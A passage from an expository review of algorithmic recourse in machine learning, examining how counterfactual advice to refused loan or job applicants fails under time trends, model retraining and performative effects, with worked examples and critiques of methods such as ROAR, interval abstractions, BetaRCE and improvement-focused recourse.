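De Toni and colleagues conclude that the push needed never falls over time, so that advice issued now becomes invalid later. This is true for the person who starts at 0, but not for the one who starts at −1. Half of that person's initial shortfall disappears with each step, and at first this outweighs the trend. If the advice at step 1 is a push of 0.60, it is more than enough at steps 2 and 3 and falls short only at step 4. For the push to rise at every step from t onwards, its value at step t must be no larger than

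c(t + 1) / (1 − α)

At step 1 this limit is 0.4. The first person's 0.10 is below it and the second person's 0.60 is above it.

The result about stationary worlds holds for the subgroup's average, but not for a person whose unusual starting position the bank knows. In the example without the trend, the person who starts at −1 needs a push of 0.5 at step 1, 0.25 at step 2 and 0.125 at step 3. The push advised for step 1 still works later, but it is larger than necessary. If the bank's threshold is above the average, someone might instead be refused during an unusually good spell, slip back towards the average and need a larger push later.

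### How long a safety margin lasts

An obvious precaution is to recommend more than the minimum. Robust recourse means choosing an action that works for the person's present data and for any data within a chosen distance ε of it. In the example with the trend, the person who starts at 0 could aim for a push of 0.40 at step 1 instead of 0.10. That is also enough at step 2, but it falls 0.025 short at step 3. A push of 0.60 lasts one step longer. Eventually, each further step requires about 0.2 more.

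De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will defeat the advice. Their proof constructs a trend that has no effect until a certain date and then subtracts exactly what the action added. A bank therefore cannot choose a margin that is safe whatever happens to the economy. A margin can still help, because many trends would not use it up. A rising trend helps the applicant, and one that lowers the index by 0.2 in total and then stops never uses up a margin of 0.3.

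Margins also require more of applicants. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticises current methods for placing the whole burden of keeping advice valid on the individual, and argues that decision-makers should share it. Robust advice also tends to steer people towards common profiles. In hiring, for example, it can favour applicants with formal degrees and unbroken careers over those who are self-taught.

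### Setbacks along the way

Unlike trends, which affect many people over a long time, some changes are one person's bad luck. In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) study unfavourable changes beyond a person's control, such as savings that grow less than intended. They distinguish setbacks in the features the person is trying to change from shifts in the features that were supposed to stay the same.

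The advice that takes the least effort to follow brings the person only just across the decision boundary, so a setback in a feature they are changing will always invalidate it. But the person can always make up for the setback by changing that feature further in the same direction.

A shift in another feature can be permanent. In Virgolin and Fracaros's example, a financial crisis raises inflation so much that the bank stops granting certain loans. The applicant can then reach the recommended savings and still have no way to get the loan.

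The claim that people can always make up for setbacks assumes that they have enough time. The study's constraints limit which features can change and in which direction, but they don't include a deadline. An applicant who has to buy a house by June may be no more able to recover from a setback in May than from a financial crisis.

The claim also assumes that people aim for a target value. De Toni and colleagues instead model an action as a fixed increase, so someone told to add 0.10 to the index stops after adding that amount, even if the index has fallen in the meantime. An applicant who knows that the target is zero would notice the shortfall and keep going. Giving people targets instead of increases would prevent some of the failures in this model, but it would require more effort from them and would not help with features they cannot influence.

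Planning for setbacks can change which advice is best. In one example from Virgolin and Fracaros, a heart patient can treat a vitamin deficiency at a cost of 3 or high blood pressure at a cost of 4. The largest plausible setback would raise these costs to 5.5 and 5 respectively, so treating the blood pressure is the safer choice, even though it costs more when there is no setback.

They tested these ideas on five datasets, including ones on credit risk, income and reoffending. For each dataset, they decided by hand how far each feature might plausibly shift. For example, they allowed savings to end up 10% below the intended amount, and a defendant's age to rise by two years because of court delays. They then applied 100 random shifts to each counterfactual point.

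When the search had ignored possible shifts, people typically needed 5 to 10 times the planned effort, and on the income data sometimes more than 100 times. The ratio can be this large when the planned change is small compared with normal fluctuations. Suppose someone needs to raise their income from 52,000 to 52,500, does so, and then loses 5% of it, or 2,625. Making up the loss brings the total effort to 500 + 2,625 = 3,125, more than six times the plan.

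Robust advice took between 1 and 7 times as much effort to follow as ordinary advice when nothing went wrong, but saved a lot of effort when something did. It worked well for the features that people were changing. For the other features, the method estimated robustness from 64 random nearby points, which did not always help. The exact ratios depend on the shifts that Virgolin and Fracaros chose, and they expect experts in each field would choose better shifts.

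### Bounding the change in the score

Some people may prefer easy advice that slowly loses its effect to demanding advice that lasts. To describe how fast the effect fades, De Toni and colleagues define an "invalidation rate", the average absolute change in the model's output for someone who has carried out the action:

Δh = E|h′(x′) − h(x)|

Here h and x are the model and the person's features at time t, and h′ and x′ are the model and features at t + τ. This rate includes improvements, as well as changes too small to affect the decision, so despite its name it is not the share of people whom the bank refuses.

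For a linear model with weights β, the change in output splits into two parts:

β′·x′ − β·x = (β′ − β)·x′ + β·(x′ − x)

The first part comes from changes in the model and the second from changes in the person. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. If there are d features, and all weights and feature values lie between −k and k, no vector of weights or features is longer than k√d. Therefore

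Δh ≤ k√d × E‖β′ − β‖ + k√d × E‖x′ − x‖

Both the preprint and the published version omit the factor k√d from the second term of the theorem, although the proof in the appendix includes it. Without this factor, the theorem is false. For example, if k is 2 and a single feature with a fixed weight of 2 rises from 0 to 1, the output changes by 2, but the printed bound is 1.

A corollary for processes with trends has a related mistake. It leaves out the fluctuations around the trend because their average change is zero, but the average size of those changes is not zero. With a fixed model and no trend, the corollary gives a bound of zero even though the person's score still fluctuates.

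Neither mistake affects the other results. Even the corrected bound is of little practical use unless the features are rescaled. In the loan example, k has to be at least 60 to cover an income of 60,000. If income falls by 2,000, the bound is 60 × √2 × 2, or about 170 points, but the score falls by 2.

The effort an action takes can also drift. An evening course may be much harder for someone who has had a child since the refusal. De Toni and colleagues derive a similar bound on the change in effort, which depends partly on how much the person's priorities have shifted.

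### Planning for a forecast

If a fixed margin takes no account of where the world is heading, the natural alternative is to forecast the person's future data and find an action that works there. The algorithm of De Toni and colleagues does this for subgroup recourse:

1. Draw a number of possible versions of the person at time t + τ from a forecasting model. The experiments used 20.
2. Find the version for which the present candidate action works worst.
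3. Adjust the action to work better for that version, with a penalty for demanding too much.
4. Repeat until the action works on average for every version, or until further adjustments stop helping.

When a bank allows for uncertainty, using forecasts can make its advice more or less demanding than using a fixed margin. Suppose the loan applicant has a score of 72 and needs 80. With a fixed margin of 5 points, the advice has to work from a score of 67, so the applicant needs to gain 13 points. If the forecasts for next year are 64, 67, 68 and 71, the advice has to work from the lowest, so the applicant needs to gain 16. If they are 74, 76 and 79, a gain of 6 is enough.

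The algorithm must run separately for each date, which is inconvenient for someone who does not know when they will finish. Ceccon and colleagues instead train a system to give advice that stays valid throughout a chosen period, so people can delay their next application.

De Toni and colleagues first tested their algorithm on simulated people with three features, using the true causal equations. Under steady, seasonal and combined trends, its advice stayed valid more often than robust advice that ignored time. A larger margin did not always help the other methods, and it made some of them worse in one of the two simulated worlds.

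They then used three familiar datasets: Adult, from a census; COMPAS, on defendants and reoffending; and Loan, a simulation based on German credit records. This time the algorithm had to learn the causal equations from the first 50 steps. The table gives the algorithm's validity, followed by the best result of any other method at the same step.

| Data | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
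| Adult | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| COMPAS | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.87 |
| Loan | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.39 |

The forecasts helped most on Loan, where validity at step 100 was 0.72, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. But the standard deviation over the ten runs was 0.41, close to the largest possible for an average of 0.72, so the advice must have worked for nearly everyone in most runs and for almost nobody in the others.

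On COMPAS, the forecasts underestimated the trend, and by step 100 a subgroup method with a small margin did better. With perfect forecasts, validity was 100% at every step on both Loan and COMPAS, so the weak point is the forecasting, which is also the hardest part to get right in practice.

The comparison in the table is slightly biased against the algorithm, because nobody knows in advance which of the other methods will do best. The subgroup method that did best on COMPAS at step 100 had a validity of only 0.15 on Loan.

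On the Loan dataset, the forecast-based method recommended that the applicant work on income, which was trending downward, while the other methods left income out. On Adult, it recommended changing only working hours, while the robust subgroup method also recommended more education because it could not identify which feature would drift. In most of the other tests, however, the forecast-based advice was more demanding than the alternatives.

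These tests are not very realistic. De Toni and colleagues added the trends themselves, including a seasonal swing that repeats about every six steps, and the steps have no unit such as months. In Adult and COMPAS the simulated people never age, and in Loan their age moves up and down at random. The only feature treated as changeable in COMPAS is the number of prior offences, which people cannot lower except perhaps by having a record expunged.

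The seasonal swing may explain why some advice regained validity. On COMPAS, the validity of one method that ignores causes fell from 1.00 at step 50 to 0.56 at step 60, then rose to 0.75 at step 70. Under a seasonal trend, an applicant who follows the advice and is still refused by the bank might succeed by applying again a little later.

Better tests would need records of real people who were refused, acted and applied again. De Toni and colleagues note that banks have such records but rarely share them. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from large online platforms, and they suggest extending this kind of access to other fields.

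### Recomputing the advice

De Toni and colleagues argue that an applicant who asks for new advice when the old advice fails, instead of relying on forecasts, can face the same problem again, because the new advice also takes time to carry out. Alice might finish her degree, learn that she now needs a 10% higher income, and find when she gets it that the requirements for her have changed again.

Whether an applicant ever catches up depends on how fast she can improve compared with the drift. Suppose she is 8 points short and can gain 5 points a year, while drift takes away 2. She closes the gap by 3 points a year, so she catches up in two years and eight months.

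| Round of advice | Points to gain | Years taken | Points short at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The shortfall shrinks in every round and disappears after 8 / (5 − 2) years, or about 2.7 years. With an accurate forecast, the bank could have told the applicant at the start to gain 13.3 points over 2.7 years and apply once. If drift took away 5 points a year or more, the applicant would never catch up.

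Repeated refusals can also do harm. De Toni and colleagues mention "scarred borrowers", who stop applying because they expect the bank to turn them down. But applicants could get new advice without being refused if the bank let them enter their latest data at any time. The applicant in the table would then see after 1.6 years that they were still 3.2 points short, keep going, and apply only once. This needs no forecast, so it avoids the kind of error that spoiled the advice on COMPAS.

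Recomputing is less useful when the first step is large and hard to reverse. Someone who spends three years on a degree that turns out not to be enough cannot get those years back, so a forecast is most useful before they enrol. After that, regular updates can correct the forecast's errors. Doctors face a similar problem when they choose each treatment based on how the patient responded to the last one, and De Toni and colleagues expect their results to extend to such plans.

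## When the model is retrained

A plan that allows for drift in the applicant's finances can still fail if the bank changes its model before the applicant reapplies. In the loan example, the bank told the applicant that an income of 60,000 would have been enough. Suppose the applicant gets a rise to 60,000 and applies again after a year, now with three years in the job. The old rule would give 60 + 30 = 90 points, ten more than the applicant needs. But the bank has retrained its model on newer data, and the new rule gives only five points for each year in the job. The applicant scores 60 + 15 = 75, and the bank refuses the loan again.

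Ferrario and Loi call it an unfortunate counterfactual event when someone follows the advice and the retrained model rejects them again.

### The eight cases

Between the advice and the next decision, the person's data, the model and the outcome can each change or stay the same, which gives eight combinations. Ferrario and Loi count the data as changed only if the person has reached the counterfactual point.

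| Case | Person's data | Model | Outcome | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Same | Nothing |
| 2 | Changed | Same | Same | Impossible, because this model approves the counterfactual point |
| 3 | Same | Changed | Same | The new model also refuses the original application |
| 4 | Changed | Changed | Same | An unfortunate counterfactual event |
| 5 | Same | Changed | Changed | The new model approves the original application |
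| 6 | Changed | Same | Changed | The advice works as intended |
| 7 | Same | Same | Changed | Impossible, because the same model gives the same data the same outcome |
| 8 | Changed | Changed | Changed | The advice works despite the retraining |

Someone who has carried out the advice can only be in case 4, 6 or 8, which are the cases that matter to Ferrario and Loi. That person gets approval unless the model has been retrained, in which case the outcome depends on the new model.

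Case 8 includes some people whose effort was unnecessary. If the new rule gives eight points for each year in the job, the applicant with 60,000 and three years scores 84 and gets the loan, while the original application would have scored 68 and been refused. If it gives 15 points, the original application would have scored 52 + 30 = 82, so the applicant did not need the rise. Ferrario and Loi set case 5 aside because nobody in it has followed any advice, but the case matters to an applicant deciding whether to make an expensive change now or try again next year.

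They also describe the new model in case 4 as giving a "wrong outcome" for the counterfactual point, which is too strong as a general description. If the bank's newer records show that long employment predicts repayment less well than before, a refusal at 75 points may be a better prediction than the old approval. The refusal has no such justification if the rule changed only through some accident of training. Both kinds of change occur in the early experiments.

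### How often retraining breaks advice

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) were the first to try to measure the problem, in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They trained a model on one set of records and generated advice for the people it classified unfavourably. Then they trained a second model of the same type on a different set and counted how many of the recommended points the second model rejected. Their largest dataset covered bail decisions, with about 8,400 records from 1978 and 8,600 from 1980. The table gives the share of advice that failed under the 1980 model, for two methods of generating advice.

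| Model | Wachter and colleagues' method | Ustun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 97% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 3% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 19% |
| Large neural network | 0.1% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.5% | 0% |

Almost all the advice failed for some models and almost none for others, although only two years separated the records. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the logistic regression was right about 94% of the time in the first period and 95% in the second. No type of model is safe in general. The second set of German credit records only corrected coding errors in the first, yet more than a third of the advice from both methods failed for the random forest, as did 96% of the advice from a causal method.

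Rawal and colleagues also showed that, under simplifying assumptions, cheaper advice is more likely to fail, because it tends to leave people closer to the decision boundary. For a linear model whose boundary moves a distance s against applicants, the share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−ρs)

where 1/ρ is the average distance of the recommended points beyond the old boundary. If these points are on average 2 points above the bank's threshold, raising the threshold by 2 defeats 63% of the advice, and raising it by 4 defeats 86%.

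Recommending larger changes is an unreliable way to keep advice valid when a neural network is retrained. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) retrained networks on the same data with a different random start, or with a single record removed. Up to 94% of the counterfactual points changed class. In all but one of their comparisons, the size of the recommended change explained only around 5% of the variation in failure rates.

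Moving further past a linear model's single boundary is always safer, but a neural network can have many boundaries. It might approve incomes from 60,000 to 66,000, refuse those from 66,000 to 70,000 for no good reason, and approve everything above that. An applicant who aims for 65,000 to be safe is then closer to a refusal than one who aims for 63,000. Black and colleagues search for points where the network is confident and its output changes slowly as the input changes. This made advice more consistent with a fairly small increase in the changes it asked for, but their supporting theorem covers only networks where just the last layer is retrained.

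### Adding old advice to the training data

Ferrario and Loi propose that the organisation deal with the problem when it retrains the model. The bank would add every counterfactual point it has given out to the new training data, labelled with the favourable outcome. The new model would then tend to approve an applicant with 60,000 and two years in the job. Before using the model, the bank would check how many of the old points it approves and how confidently. Ferrario and Loi suggest giving most weight to the advice that people are most likely to carry out.

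Adding counterfactual points to the training data requires no assumption about the kind of change. It also requires nothing more of the applicant, because the bank can still recommend the nearest counterfactual point. But it doesn't guarantee approval for any one applicant, because the new model is also fitted to the rest of the data and may still reject some of the added points.

In *The Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Over Time*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) tested adding counterfactual points to the training data, using neural networks and a series of shifts in the data. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues report in their survey, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, that the added points made advice more likely to stay valid. They also note that these points don't come from the same population as the real data and can unbalance it. In the German credit records, for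 example, 300 of 1,000 customers are bad risks. Adding 300 counterfactual points labelled as good risks lowers that share from 30% to 23%. Ferrario and Loi suggest standard corrections, such as giving the rarer class more weight.

A more serious objection is that the labels may be false. Suppose the bank approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%. Its new records include 100 customers with an income of about 60,000 and two years in the job, and 85 of them repaid. A model trained on these records will refuse such applicants. Now the bank adds 60 counterfactual points from the same region, all labelled "repaid". The apparent repayment rate rises to 145 out of 160, or 91%, so the model approves everyone in that region, including people who never received advice, although the true rate is still 85%.

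Ferrario and Loi reply that the added points represent possible people, who become real when someone follows the advice. But this only shows that an applicant with those features can exist. The bank finds out whether that applicant repays only after lending to them. Until then, the labels on the added points are the old model's predictions, and the bank is training its new model partly on them.

How much harm this does depends on why the model would otherwise have changed. If the cause is a new random start, the old prediction is about as good as the new one, and the added points mainly make the model more consistent. If the cause is a recession, the bank may need to correct the old predictions.

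### Preparing for the worst model

Other remedies change the advice and leave the training alone. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for a point that would still work under the worst change to the model that they consider plausible. Their method, ROAR, solves

x″ = arg min over x″ of max over δ ∈ Δ of [ ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″) ]

Here x is the applicant's present data, x″ is the recommended point, and M_δ is the model after a change δ in its parameters. The loss ℓ and the cost c correspond to the loss and the distance in the original formula for the counterfactual point, with approval coded as 1, and λ is the weight on the cost. The set Δ contains the plausible changes, and can limit how far each parameter moves or how far they all move together.

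The algorithm starts from the applicant's present data and repeats two steps. First it finds the change within Δ that does the most damage to the current candidate, then it moves the candidate slightly to reduce the loss and cost under that change. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) points out that the first step may find only a local maximum and miss a worse change.

In the loan example, suppose the bank expects that the points for each year in the job could fall from ten to as low as five, and nothing else changes. In the worst case, the applicant who earns 52,000 and has two years in the job scores 62, 18 points short. The robust advice is to earn 70,000 or to stay until they have 5.6 years in the job. At 70,000, the applicant from the start of this section would have scored 85 under the new rule and got the loan.

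Requiring robustness can also change which advice looks easiest. When 5,000 of income counts as much as one year in the job, the ordinary search recommends staying in the job. But the robust options, 3.6 more years in the job or a rise of 18,000 in income, are equally demanding. Staying loses its advantage because it relies on the model's weight on years in the job, which may fall when the model is retrained.

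Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three pairs of datasets. For logistic regression, the table gives the validity of the advice after retraining, followed by its average cost. The cost is the sum of the changes, measured roughly in standard deviations.

| Where the new data came from | Wachter and colleagues | Ustun and colleagues | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected German credit records | 54%, cost 1.02 | 53%, cost 0.85 | 94%, cost 3.13 |
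| Small-business loans from a different period | 31%, cost 3.57 | 16%, cost 1.50 | 98%, cost 3.14 |
| A different Portuguese school | 29%, cost 8.37 | 43%, cost 5.29 | 67%, cost 10.88 |

On the credit records, robust advice required about three times as much change as ordinary advice. On the business loans, it required twice as much change as Ustun and colleagues' method, but less than Wachter and colleagues' method, whose search had evidently not found the nearest points.

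Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost, but it rules out very little. One of its terms is

D × √( ln(1/η) / 2 )

where D is the largest possible distance between two people and η is the probability that the limit fails to hold. For η = 5%, this term alone is 1.22 × D, more than the distance between the two most different people. Advice this demanding does occur. When Xuan and colleagues applied ROAR to a neural network, the average recommended change could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset. They considered such advice impractical.

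Such a large change does not necessarily make the advice safe, either. In *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024) tested a tuned version of ROAR with neural networks on diabetes data. Its recommended changes were more than 13 times as large as those of an ordinary method, yet only about 41% stayed valid after retraining, compared with at least 85% for the ordinary one. Upadhyay and colleagues had reported validity of 72% to 97% for neural networks. ROAR replaces a neural network with a linear approximation around the applicant, which probably becomes misleading when the recommended point is far away.

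### Guarantees for every model in a range

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to guarantee that advice will still work after retraining, assuming that retraining keeps the model's structure and moves each parameter by at most δ. The method replaces each parameter with the interval from δ below its present value to δ above it, then computes the lowest output that any combination of values in these intervals can produce for someone who follows the advice. If that output means approval, the advice leads to approval under every model in the range.

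One of their examples is a model that approves if −x₁ + x₂ is at least zero. A person at (0.7, 0.5) scores −0.2, and raising x₂ to 0.7 is just enough. Now let each weight move by up to 0.1. The worst rule for this person is

−1.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.14

so the point (0.7, 0.7) is not safe. With x₂ at 0.86 the worst score is −0.77 + 0.774 = 0.004, which is enough. The guarantee therefore requires a change of 0.36 instead of 0.20, or 80% more.

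To find such points, Jiang and colleagues either use an existing method to generate progressively safer advice until it passes the test, or choose the nearest real case in the data that passes. They also define a stricter condition that every model in the range must still reject the person's original data. This excludes cases where the person would have been approved without doing anything.

For a linear model, the test takes one line of arithmetic, because in the worst case every weight shifts as far as the range allows in the direction that lowers the applicant's score. For neural networks, the test can be very slow. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that deciding whether some model in the range would reject a given point is NP-complete. Checking any one model is quick, since it only requires running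 the point through it. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies the formula. Marzari and colleagues build a network where the values of certain weights, chosen within their ranges, represent the assignment. Some choice of weights reverses the decision exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast robustness test would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

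This result concerns the hardest cases, and optimisation software can still handle many practical ones. Jiang and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, which searches systematically over combinations of discrete choices and continuous values. For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues sample models at random from the range to estimate, with a stated level of confidence, how much change a point can tolerate. *Probabilistically robust counterfactual explanations under model changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to transformers for tabular data.

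Protecting an applicant against nearly all models in a range can take a much smaller margin than protecting against all of them. Suppose a linear model has 100 weights, each of which may move by up to δ, and an applicant's features all equal 1. In the worst case, the score falls by 100δ. If the weights instead move independently and uniformly at random within their ranges, most of the changes cancel out, and the total change has a standard deviation of only about 5.8δ. A margin of roughly 9.5δ then protects the applicant against 95% of the models.

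### Guarantees for most retrained models

A bank can also retrain its model many times instead of guessing how far the parameters will move. In Stępka and colleagues' method, BetaRCE, the bank specifies what kind of retraining it expects, such as a new random start, a different network size or a resampled set of training data. It then trains models of that kind, 32 in the main experiments, and counts how many approve a proposed point.

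BetaRCE uses this count to calculate a lower limit, at a chosen level of confidence, for the share of all such models that would approve. If all 32 approve, the limit at 95% confidence is about 94%. One refusal lowers it to about 88%, so if the bank wants to promise approval by at least 90% of models, all 32 must approve. If a point fails the test, the method looks for the closest one that passes. The bank can use the same 32 models for every applicant.

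The table gives results for neural networks on HELOC, the home equity credit data. BetaRCE started from the ordinary advice and aimed for 90%.

| Kind of retraining | Ordinary advice: validity | Distance | BetaRCE: validity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | 75.2% | 2.78 | 90.2% | 2.91 |
| Different network size | 86.2% | 2.78 | 93.5% | 2.93 |
| Resampled training data | 79.4% | 2.78 | 88.0% | 4.50 |

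Protecting the advice against a new random start required only about 4% more change from applicants, while protecting it against resampled data required 62% more and narrowly missed the target. An older method, RobX, did better on resampled data, with a validity of 95.7% at a distance of 3.94. It moves the advice to a region where the model also approves similar cases. But RobX needs tuning for each dataset, and its settings don't correspond to a stated probability of success.

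BetaRCE's guarantee covers only the kind of retraining that the bank specified. When Stępka and colleagues tested advice against a different kind, validity fell by up to 4 percentage points. All three kinds of retraining use the original records, so these tests provide little evidence about whether advice would stay valid in a recession.

*Don't Explain Noise* (2022) tests advice after new records arrive. It generates the advice from a random forest trained on 80% of the data, then checks it against a second forest trained on all of the data. The basic method reached its target for validity on five of eight datasets. Two of the three failures were on the smallest datasets, with 395 and 1,000 records, where a few new cases can change a forest considerably. A more cautious version of the method succeeded on all three datasets where the basic one failed. But the added records were a random part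 of the same dataset, so this test doesn't include economic change either.

### Do the assumed changes resemble real ones?

Ranges of parameters are an awkward way to describe a changing economy. If the bank doubled every number in its rule, to 2 × income + 20 × years with a threshold of 160, the weights would change a lot but the decisions would stay the same. Stępka and colleagues criticise parameter ranges for this reason. The problem is worse for neural networks, because training from a new random start can produce very different weights but similar predictions.

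A single limit for all parameters can also make advice far too demanding. Suppose the bank measures income in units of 10,000, so that its old rule gives ten points for each unit and ten for each year in the job. δ has to be 5 to cover the fall from ten points to five for a year in the job. But a δ of 5 also allows the points for each unit of income to fall to five. Even if the threshold stays at 80, an applicant with two years in the job would then need an income of 140,000 to be safe. If the bank had known that only the weight on years would fall, it could have recommended 70,000.

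Upadhyay and colleagues justify small ranges by arguing that regularly updated models change only a little each time. This is reasonable for one update. But if the bank retrains every three months and the applicant takes three years to act, the model will have been updated twelve times. If each update moves a weight by up to δ in the same direction, the total change can reach 12δ. The range should therefore grow with the time lag τ, but the ROAR formula does not include τ.

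The small-business loans are the best evidence against this objection. They date from 1989 to 2012, which includes the 2008 financial crisis, and ROAR's advice still had a validity of 98% with a fairly narrow range. But with the same range, validity was only 67% when the data came from a different school. The bank has to choose the range in advance, and one that works for one change may be too narrow for another.

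Some researchers instead allow the weights to change freely as long as the model's output for each person stays the same on average and varies little for realistic cases. Marzari and colleagues show that a guarantee under this assumption does not carry over to parameter ranges. The assumption also doesn't suit a recession, when a bank would expect its estimates of repayment to fall for many applicants at once.

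*Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts*, a 2025 workshop paper, puts the limit on the data by assuming that the new records lie within a certain Wasserstein distance of the old ones. This distance is the smallest average change needed to turn the old records into the new ones. For example, it is 2,000 if every customer's income falls by 2,000, or if one customer in ten loses 20,000 of income and the others lose nothing.

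The method simulates many changes within this limit and estimates the probability that a counterfactual point stays valid. In experiments on real data, its advice was more often valid than advice based on parameter ranges and required less change from the person. The guarantee is only a probability, and it depends on the limit and on how the simulation samples changes within it. The two falls in income above are equally large by this measure, but they could lead to very different numbers of defaults and so to different models.

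This approach lets a bank measure the distance between its records from one year to the next, and allow for more change when advice takes longer to carry out. The estimate will be too low if the bank has seen only calm years. Ferrario and Loi give the example of a man who has run a profitable pub for ten years and seems unlikely to default, until the Covid-19 pandemic leaves him without a stable income. A bank that set its limit by comparing its records for 2018 and 2019 would not have allowed for that.

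## When many people follow the advice

When a bank advises thousands of refused applicants and enough of them follow the advice, it can stop working even if the economy is steady. The bank may retrain its model on the followers' records and find that the features they changed no longer predict repayment as well as before. Researchers call this a performative effect, which is a change in the data, and so in the next model, that people cause by acting on the model's output or on advice about it. The advice can also fail because the bank has a fixed number of loans to give and more applicants reach the old threshold than it can lend to.

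### Causes and signs of qualification

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software engineering jobs. In the company's records, suitable applicants usually have a master's degree in the subject or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The company could therefore advise people it turns down to get the degree or publish code more often.

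The degree is a cause of qualification, because studying makes people better engineers, while coding activity is an effect, because good engineers tend to publish more code. An applicant who gets the degree improves, meaning that their qualification changes. An applicant who installs a tool that publishes trivial changes every day is gaming the model, meaning that they change the prediction without changing their qualification. Gaming is not necessarily dishonest, since the applicant may be doing what the company recommended.

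Suppose 80 of 100 active applicants are qualified, but only 20 of 100 inactive ones are, and the company interviews anyone whose estimated chance of being qualified is at least 60%. All the inactive applicants then install the tool. Now only 100 of the 200 applicants with active profiles, or 50%, are qualified, so a retrained model rejects all of them, including the 80 qualified engineers who were active from the start.

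Ordinary causal recourse does not prevent this, because it looks for the cheapest action that is likely to change the decision. König had earlier proposed an alternative with other colleagues, called improvement-focused causal recourse, which looks for the cheapest action that is likely to make the person qualified. The two differ only in the condition that the action a must satisfy for a person with features x:

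causal recourse: P(approved after a | x) ≥ t

improvement-focused recourse: P(qualified after a | x) ≥ t

Here t is the required chance of success. Publishing more code can satisfy the first condition but not the second.

### When followers differ from everyone else

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if, whenever someone follows it and the old model would then have approved them, the best retrained model approves them too. This must hold whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

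Advice meets this standard if followers are exactly as likely to be qualified as other people with the same features. Knowing who followed the advice then does not improve the prediction, so retraining need not change it. König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, this condition can fail in only two ways. The advice may tell people to change an effect of qualification, as with coding activity. Alternatively, the decision or the advice may depend on an effect, which can make the followers an unusual group even if they change only causes.

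The example of the second problem also involves a degree and coding activity. Applicants' autonomy, which is not recorded, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, or above 0.45 if they have a degree. Half of the applicants have a degree, and all of those are active on GitHub. Among the others, only the qualified are active. The company interviews anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified.

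| Applicant | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, active | 55% | Interview |
| No degree, active | 100% | Interview |
| No degree, inactive | 0% | Refusal |

The company advises the people it refuses to get a degree, and a degree does help them. But their autonomy lies between 0 and 0.55, and only those above 0.45 become qualified. That is about 18% of them (0.10 / 0.55), compared with 55% of the people who already had a degree.

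Suppose the company retrains on 1,000 records, 200 of them from followers. Of the 800 original applicants, 400 have a degree, and 220 of those are qualified. All 200 followers now have a degree, and about 36 are qualified. That makes 256 of 600 degree holders qualified, or 43%, so the new model refuses them all. König and colleagues give a figure of about 48% because they overlook that only half of the original applicants have a degree, but the decision is the same. By the same calculation, the refusals begin once followers make up a little over 7% of the records.

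Whether improvement-focused recourse would recommend this degree depends on how it estimates the benefit. The individual estimate accounts for the lack of coding activity and gives an 18% chance, which is too low if the required chance is 50%. The subgroup estimate must ignore coding activity because a degree affects it. It therefore gives 55%, the figure for all applicants if they had a degree, so the method recommends the degree.

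The company could avoid the problem by leaving coding activity out of the model. It would then reject everyone without a degree, and 55% of these people would be qualified after getting one, the same share as among existing degree holders. But the model would be right about only 55% of the original applicants, down from 77.5%, and the company would reject every good self-taught engineer.

### What makes advice on causes safe

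König and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough to make advice performatively valid as long as it changes only causes. One is that the unrecorded influences are new each time. In their example, a psychiatric patient asks to spend a day outside the clinic. Staff decide from a general risk score and a quick examination, and the result depends partly on things like the weather, which will be different at the next request. A refusal today therefore doesn't help predict the unrecorded influences on the next request. New noise makes it harder to give individual advice about the future, but here it prevents the advice from becoming invalid because people follow it.

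Under the other condition, the unrecorded influences stay the same, and a person's features reveal as much about those influences after the action as before. Linear equations with added noise meet this condition, as do some equations that multiply by the noise. The degree example does not, because coding activity reveals something about autonomy only in people without a degree.

Neither condition protects advice to change an effect. Suppose the clinic's scores run so that higher is safer, and the patient may go out if

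general score + examination score ≥ 0

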